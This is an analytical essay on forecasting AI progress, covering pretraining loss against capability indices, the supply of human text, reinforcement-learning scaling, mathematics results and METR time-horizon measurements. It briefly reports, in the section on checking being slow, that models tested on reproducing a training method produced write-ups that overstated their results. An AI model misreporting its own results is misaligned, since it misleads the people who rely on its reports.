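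Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the numbers.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140 respectively.

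These results don't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models straight after pretraining. OpenAI likewise measures the loss of the base model, before any later training, so two products built on the same base model have the same loss by definition, however differently they behave. Loss can be a good measure of what pretraining has achieved but miss most of the difference between two finished models.

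Kaplan also chose these examples to make a point, and loss appears to predict performance better in a broader sample. Ivanov predicted the Epoch index for the 19 open models from each model's release date and the loss of its base model, which together explained 90% of the variation in the index. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out over 18 months.

The release date is a proxy for everything that improved apart from pretraining. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress, if leading private models behave like open ones, which he considers far from certain.

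The 90% may overstate how well the formula forecasts, because Ivanov fitted it to the same 19 models it describes and did not use it to predict later ones. The formula also predicts an average over many benchmarks, which is much easier than predicting one task. The relationship could stop holding if companies trained their models to meet a limit on loss. Kaplan warns that they could change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet have an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, because −ln(0) is infinite.

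### Breaks in the capability indices

Trends in capability indices have broken at different times from the trend in loss. According to Epoch AI, its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, began growing 40% faster around October 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in those years. In 2026, the loss fell steeply, but the indices had no matching break.

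The first break is hard to explain because several things changed within a few months in 2024. Companies used more reinforcement learning, their models started to write out long chains of reasoning, and users let them use more computation on each answer. One of Epoch AI's measures, based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

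A combined trend can also hide differences between companies. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, separates the index by developer. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when they adopted reasoning. Anthropic's rate showed no break then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute this later break to AI systems helping with AI research. The comment suggests instead that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. If so, each company sped up once, and the two breaks are not a good reason to expect the industry's rate to double again.

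A one-off jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 7 points at once. Over the half-year that includes the jump, the index rises by 14.5 points, a rate of 29 a year, although the underlying pace is unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects something like this in METR's graph of Anthropic's index, where the trend after the break is 29 points a year. dprkay accepts METR's argument against a jump alone, but finds that a jump with the first of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data well. The two readings give quite different forecasts for the following year, and telling them apart will require data from more models.

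The loss improved faster in 2026, but the indices did not. A note that METR researchers published on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, may help explain why. It proposes that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output, for instance to reason at length or correct mistakes. Better use of output can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and the balance between the two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Epoch's index and METR's own capability index, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses to follow progress, both let models write as much as is useful. A change in one factor could therefore offset a change in the other.

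By Kaplan's numbers, the offset would have to be large. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a loss that falls by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year on its own, but the record on Epoch's index has lately risen by about 19 points a year. A rate taken from two models is very uncertain, and the spacing of such an index depends partly on its assumptions. Even so, the gap is too wide for a constant ratio between loss reduction and capability gain to be believable.

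METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. WeirdML results give it a little support, because that test limits attempts and tools and showed no break in 2024, when models were learning to make better use of long outputs. A direct test would give old and new models the same strict limit on output. If METR is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss much more closely and show a break in early 2026.

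### The missing floor

The irreducible loss is the most important number in these curves for a question about limits, but neither company has published it. OpenAI must have estimated one for its code in 2023, since the formula it used for GPT-4 includes irreducible loss as the term c. The table uses three example values to show how much depends on it.

| Assumed floor | Distance to the floor at 0.91 | Distance at 0.76 | Share of the distance removed |
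|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |

The published points fit a floor of either 0.7, which would mean models have little left to learn about this code from pretraining, or 0.3, which would mean most of the improvement is still ahead.

Outsiders can't estimate the floor because OpenAI's chart shows dates, not the computation used for each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with computation on the horizontal axis. Even that might not be enough, because the models come from different recipes and their losses don't lie on one scaling curve. A fit through all of them would mix the effect of more computation with the effect of better methods. A forecaster would need several models of different sizes from a single recipe, as OpenAI had when it predicted the loss of GPT-4.

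Knowing the loss floor would not be enough to predict a model's abilities. Companies can predict loss well for a given training recipe and amount of computation, but they have not been able to predict which abilities come with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Models became able to do research mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and no formula fitted to earlier models had predicted that value rather than 0.85 or 0.60. A small remaining distance to the floor is therefore poor evidence that few abilities remain to be gained, particularly since reinforcement learning can add abilities without changing the loss.

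Companies could test whether better predictions are possible. Before training its next large model, OpenAI could publish the loss it expects, a list of tasks that current models fail, and its estimate of the new model's chance of solving each one. It did something similar in private for GPT-4, on programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Predicting performance on problems that no model has solved would be a much harder test.

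## Checking whether training can go beyond recorded human knowledge

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what people have written. That written record is finite in every domain, even in mathematics, where there is no limit to what can be discovered. A model trained only to imitate the record, like a chess program that studies only recorded human games, might therefore stop improving while most of a domain remains undiscovered.

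A model trained to imitate people can still outperform individual writers. Suppose 60% of the people who write about a question answer it correctly, and the rest make various mistakes. A model that gave answers in the same proportions would be right 60% of the time, but one that always gave the most common answer would be right every time. A model can also combine facts that no single person knows all of. But if most writers make the same mistake, or nobody has recorded the facts that would settle the question, better imitation won't help.

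A forecaster therefore needs to know how soon models will exhaust recorded human knowledge, and whether other kinds of training can improve them further after that.

### How much human text there is

The best-known estimates come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) and the same team's 2024 update. The team estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

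Much of that text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10% to 40% of it without much loss of quality, and that training on this portion repeatedly is as useful as having a few times more text. Keeping 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by three gives about 300 trillion, which matches the team's final estimate, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

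In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. A stock ten times larger would last only 2.6 years longer. Developers often train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with five times the usual amount of text per parameter, models would use up the stock by 2027.

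The estimate also depends on what developers know how to use. The 2022 estimate was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI training has already exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined disagrees with this framing, partly because models' use of data is becoming more private. Both sides could be right, since the 300 trillion tokens include only public text, not private messages, company files, images or video.

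Training on the whole stock would achieve most of the possible improvement in average loss. The team estimates that training a model on all of it at the best ratio would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 400 times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier scaling table. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the model's loss would be only about 0.02 above the floor. Most of what it still lacked would be rare knowledge, which hardly affects the average.

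### Reading the same text again

Repetition can't supply rare knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, make this precise with the Zipf model of skills, in which the chance that a token needs skill k is k^(−α)/Z. They assume that a model can learn a skill only if the text contains at least τ different tokens that use it. In a text of U different tokens, the rarest skill a model can learn is then number

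n = (U / (Zτ))^(1/α).

The formula doesn't include the number of passes over the text. If α is 1.25, ten times as much new text lets the model learn 6.3 times as many skills, while ten passes over the old text add none. For example, if a skill takes 100 varied examples to learn and the text has 30, ten passes show the model 300 examples, but only 30 different ones. Xu and colleagues took the assumption that repeated examples don't count from Michaud's work and did not test it. It probably suits skills better than isolated facts, which a model may be able to memorize from a single sentence.

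Repeating the training data helps a model learn more from it. Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens, either for one pass or for the best number of passes they found (16 or 32).

| Parameters | Loss after one pass | Loss after repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 4.87 | 3.62 |
| 257 million | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| 1.4 billion | 5.30 | 3.34 |

The repeated passes worked this well only with unusually strong weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorizing. Even then, the gains ran into a limit. For an infinitely large model with the best settings, the fitted formula gives

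L = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125,

with U in billions of tokens. The lowest possible loss is 3.30 with 100 million different tokens and 2.83 with 400 million, so no amount of extra computation on the smaller text would match a model trained on the larger one. The team also tried hiding random tokens during training to make memorizing harder. With 200 to 400 million tokens, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text.

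These experiments used about a millionth of the estimated stock, and the formula may not hold at larger scales. Its floor is especially doubtful because it fell from 0.306 to practically zero when Xu and colleagues fitted the formula without the 400-million-token runs.

### Text that models write

Models can write any amount of new text, but training on it may make later models worse. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs that found some AI-generated material in 74.2% of newly published web pages, and an estimate that 30% to 40% of the text on the active web is synthetic. The paper warns of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the diversity of human writing.

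When each new model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare knowledge disappears first. Suppose a fact appears on average once in a training set. By chance, it will be missing from the first model's text 37% of the time (e^−1), and then no later model can recover it. If the fact's frequency otherwise stays the same on average, the chance that it has vanished is 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this particular loss but adds no new knowledge.

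A reliable checker can add information that the model didn't have. If a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a computer rejects the 990 wrong ones, the check shows which ten are correct. This probably explains why Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

Companies can also pay people to write down what they know. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that spending on such data is roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to grow more than tenfold by 2030. If an expert cost $100 an hour and wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, $7 billion would buy 70 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the public stock of text. Paid writing therefore can't match the web in volume, but it can still be valuable if companies use it for skills that are rare in ordinary text.

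### How far reinforcement learning goes

Reinforcement learning is the main way to go beyond recorded human knowledge, because the reward comes from checking the result, not from human text. Jones's Hex networks, which learned from self-play alone, show that this can work. In self-play, the opponent also improves along with the learner, so the games never become too easy or too hard to learn from.

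For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to measure how success rises with this kind of training. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection, and fitted the curve

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

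R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is that share at the start, and C is the computation used in reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. R follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of C. In the longest training run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

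The ceiling varied a lot between training recipes. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling; it beat an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens, not 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
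| Better formula for turning rewards into parameter changes | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | Little effect on the ceiling |

These effects overlap, since the ceiling barely changed when Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe. The curve applies only to a fixed model and set of problems, so 0.61 is the ceiling for that combination, not for reinforcement learning in general.

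It can be hard to tell whether there is a ceiling at all. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted this S-curve and also a straight line against the logarithm of computation. The straight line has no ceiling, yet both fitted almost perfectly. When the team trained for nearly twice as long, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-curve.

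### The cost of further gains

The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3, scores on a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% on such a benchmark takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting a model think for longer achieves the same gain with about 100 times as much computation per answer.

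Ord's estimate implies a much shallower curve than Khatri and colleagues found. If the curve runs from 0 to 1, rising from 20% to 80% with 10,000 times the computation means B is about 0.3. In their best recipe, B was about 2, so a model went from 10% to 90% of its total gain with nine times the computation. The two results may be consistent, because Khatri and colleagues followed single runs on one set of problems, whereas Ord's estimate spans two generations of models. A developer who moves to harder problems whenever a run levels off would produce a series of steep curves that together could look like one shallow curve.

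Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training because developers had started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and expected slower progress from then on.

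The Epoch Capabilities Index has shown no such slowdown since. That doesn't refute the estimate, which assumes unchanged methods, and OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve quickly again in 2026. But a forecaster who used only the 10,000-fold figure would have underestimated progress.

### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, so a model must first succeed by chance. Reinforcement learning may therefore only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics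 benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Each model gets two problems.

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 56% |

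Training has quadrupled the model's average score on single attempts, but it has also nearly eliminated the approach that sometimes solved problem 2.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school arithmetic problems that the original model rarely got right, and found correct reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the original models already assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did let it solve new problems.

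Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one cause. A common training method makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the weight

(r_i − m) / (s + ε),

where r_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure, m is the group's average reward, s is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 attempts and a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens 98.4% of the time. With a success rate of one in a million, the model would have to go through the problem about 62,500 times, on average, before a single group contained a success.

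Cai and colleagues got around this by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on these solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. But the best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. Its developers would have to find human experts who can solve the problems, which brings back the limit of human knowledge.

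Some studies have found that reinforcement learning alone can increase the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues saw this on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model could rarely do. Training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, they more often saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe. Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original (2.66 on average instead of 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new to the model. If the original model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 answers.

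The dispute is partly about words. A language model gives some probability to almost every possible text, so in a sense no proof is ever completely new to it. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the original model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof is about one in 10^30, which is effectively zero. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.6%, and a few hundred attempts will probably be enough. The model could already do every step some of the time, but it can now complete a proof it never would have before. It could not have learned this by attempting the long proof, because it would never have succeeded. It would have had to start with proofs of about ten steps, which it could complete about once in a thousand attempts, and work up to longer ones.

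Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right about the training they tested, which used fairly small models and existing problem sets. Their results don't rule out reinforcement learning going further with a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty.

### Results on open problems

Open problems directly test whether a model can go beyond recorded knowledge, because nobody has written down their solutions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes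 computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

These results rule out the strongest version of the worry, that a model can't know anything people haven't already written. Models might still be limited to applying published techniques to new problems, but even that would leave a lot of room for new results. If mathematicians have published 10,000 techniques, there are about 50 million ways to combine two of them, and people can't have tried more than a small fraction.

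The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, so most were well above its level. How fast that share will rise as models improve depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. On the scale used earlier, where each problem has a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable would solve about 21% of them if the standard deviation of difficulty were 0.5, and about 15% if it were 3. OpenAI could find out which spread is closer to the truth by giving its next model the same 4,000 problems.

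The 9% overstates the share of problems solved because it counts partial progress as well as full solutions, but more attempts per problem would probably have raised it. Some problems may have been open because few people had tried them, not because they were hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open problems described earlier. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so the two results are compatible.

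### Where checking is slow

AI models have done worse at inventing training methods. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to match a recent human method they had not seen. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain their shortfall.

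Epoch AI's test was a single, demanding task. It compared the models with a human method that had already succeeded, whereas most human attempts to improve on existing methods presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same budget and no knowledge of the answer. The mathematics results instead favor the models, since a model that fails on 91% of 4,000 problems still produces hundreds of discoveries. If Epoch AI had set 4,000 research tasks, the models might have matched the human method on some of them.

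Still, progress is likely to be slower in fields that depend on experiments. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, each training step uses 768 attempts, so a run as long as their longest, 7,400 steps, needs about 5.7 million checks. At one second per check, a thousand processors can finish in about an hour and a half, but if each check is a week-long experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need more than a century.

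Experimental results are also less certain than those of a proof checker, which either accepts a proof or rejects it. When researchers compare two training methods, the results vary by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation of the results is twice the improvement they are looking for, they need about 63 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. A model trained on the results of single runs would often be rewarded for luck.

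Small, quick experiments can replace large ones only if their results carry over. For training methods they often don't. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes that looked best with little computation fell behind with more. Similarly, a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients. For each domain, a forecaster should therefore ask how much time and money it takes to check one attempt, and how often a quick check agrees with the real one. Where checks are quick and reliable, as in formal mathematics and much of programming, running out of human text may hardly slow progress. Where they are slow or misleading, models will depend for longer on existing human records and on how quickly someone can run new experiments.

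## Estimating how gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model can finish

Someone who has nothing left to learn about addition may still make a mistake when adding a thousand numbers. Similarly, a model that has learned everything in a bounded domain can still finish increasingly long tasks, as long as it keeps making fewer mistakes.

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The model then finishes the task with probability p^n. The longest task it can finish with probability s is therefore

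H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the one above it. The last improvement lets the model finish tasks ten times as long, but it would add only 0.09 percentage points on a benchmark of single steps, which a forecaster would probably call saturated. H has no upper limit as p approaches 1, even though the score on a single step can't exceed 100%.

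Whether scaling lengthens the tasks a model can finish depends on how fast the error rate falls. If every tenfold increase in computation halves the errors per step, it also roughly doubles the length of the tasks the model can finish. If some errors remain however large the model is, that length levels off.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula is too pessimistic for a model that checks its work. Suppose the model checks every step, tries again whenever it finds a mistake, and overlooks a share m of its mistakes. Its final success rate per step is

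p / (p + (1 − p)m).

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, retries whenever it finds an error, and misses only 1% of its errors, then 99.89% of the steps it accepts will be correct. It can then finish 624 steps half the time instead of 6.6, with only about 11% more attempts. A programmer who runs tests after every change benefits in the same way. But if the model has misunderstood the instructions, it may misjudge the result for the same reason, and checking will then help very little.

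Ambiguous instructions limit p for every model. Suppose one step in 200 depends on a preference the client never mentioned, and any model has an even chance of guessing it. Then p can't exceed 99.75%, and no model can finish tasks longer than about 277 steps at least half the time unless it asks the client.

### A long task that needs no knowledge

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long a task models can carry out when they are given the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, the model only had to carry out the steps.

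In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though knowing more gave them no advantage on this task.

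Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text alone didn't explain the decline. Models seem to continue the patterns in the text they are given, including mistakes. Larger models did this too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

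The team then measured how many words leading 2025 models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the success rate per step needed for each result, assuming every step is equally reliable.

| Model | Steps | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

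GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its implied advantage per step was less than 0.2 percentage points. These results strongly support the claim that short tests can hide large gains. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, where a model must choose its own steps and can often correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks.

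### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is therefore measured in human working time. The model usually works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. For some tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate instead.

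Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits the curve

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is a logistic curve like those of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

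A task must also be a coherent piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. By this standard, the additions that Sinha and colleagues set are not a long task either.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required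 little improvement in the models for this reason, but the horizons of leading models passed 30 minutes long ago.

### The trend and its error bars

Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. METR's estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its set of tasks in January (METR, 2026). The estimate for 2025 comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The latest estimate comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 20 update.

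| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Faisal, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

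The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model usually fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

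Harder tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks takes 2,400 hours of expert work, or $240,000 at $100 an hour. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

The November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure", added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some require judgement, which a computer can't easily score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

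Errors in the human timings affect the time horizons more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. If METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

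The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. The January change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had very few tasks of two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

### Horizons in everyday work

Test tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and horizons in everyday work appear to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For September 1, Naam's extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. For matched models, the ratios were only 33 and 41.

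Part of the gap may come from requests that no model could fulfil, as Naam's critics have suggested. Such requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible at every length, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a fixed error rate per step, that makes its horizon 3.7 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon becomes 18 times shorter, and above 20% there is no 80% horizon.

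The short horizons still matter to a company that wants to hand over whole projects, because some of its requests will be unclear or impossible. A comparison at 50% success would be more useful to a forecaster, because a fixed share of impossible requests distorts it much less. METR's follow-up work is also evidence of a real gap in ability, since models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer checked it.

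### Whether failures come at a constant rate

Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured by human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

P = 2^(−t/h).

The model has one parameter per agent, the half-life h, and Ord found that the model fitted METR's data reasonably well. It also predicts horizons at success rates that METR can't easily measure. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

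GPT-5 doesn't fit this prediction well. Its predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Success fell faster than predicted on short tasks and more slowly on long ones, so the failure rate per minute seems to decline as tasks get longer. This may be because long tasks contain more repetition and more alternative routes to a solution. When the models that Sinha and colleagues tested didn't write out their reasoning, their failure rate rose as tasks got longer, because their mistakes led to further mistakes.

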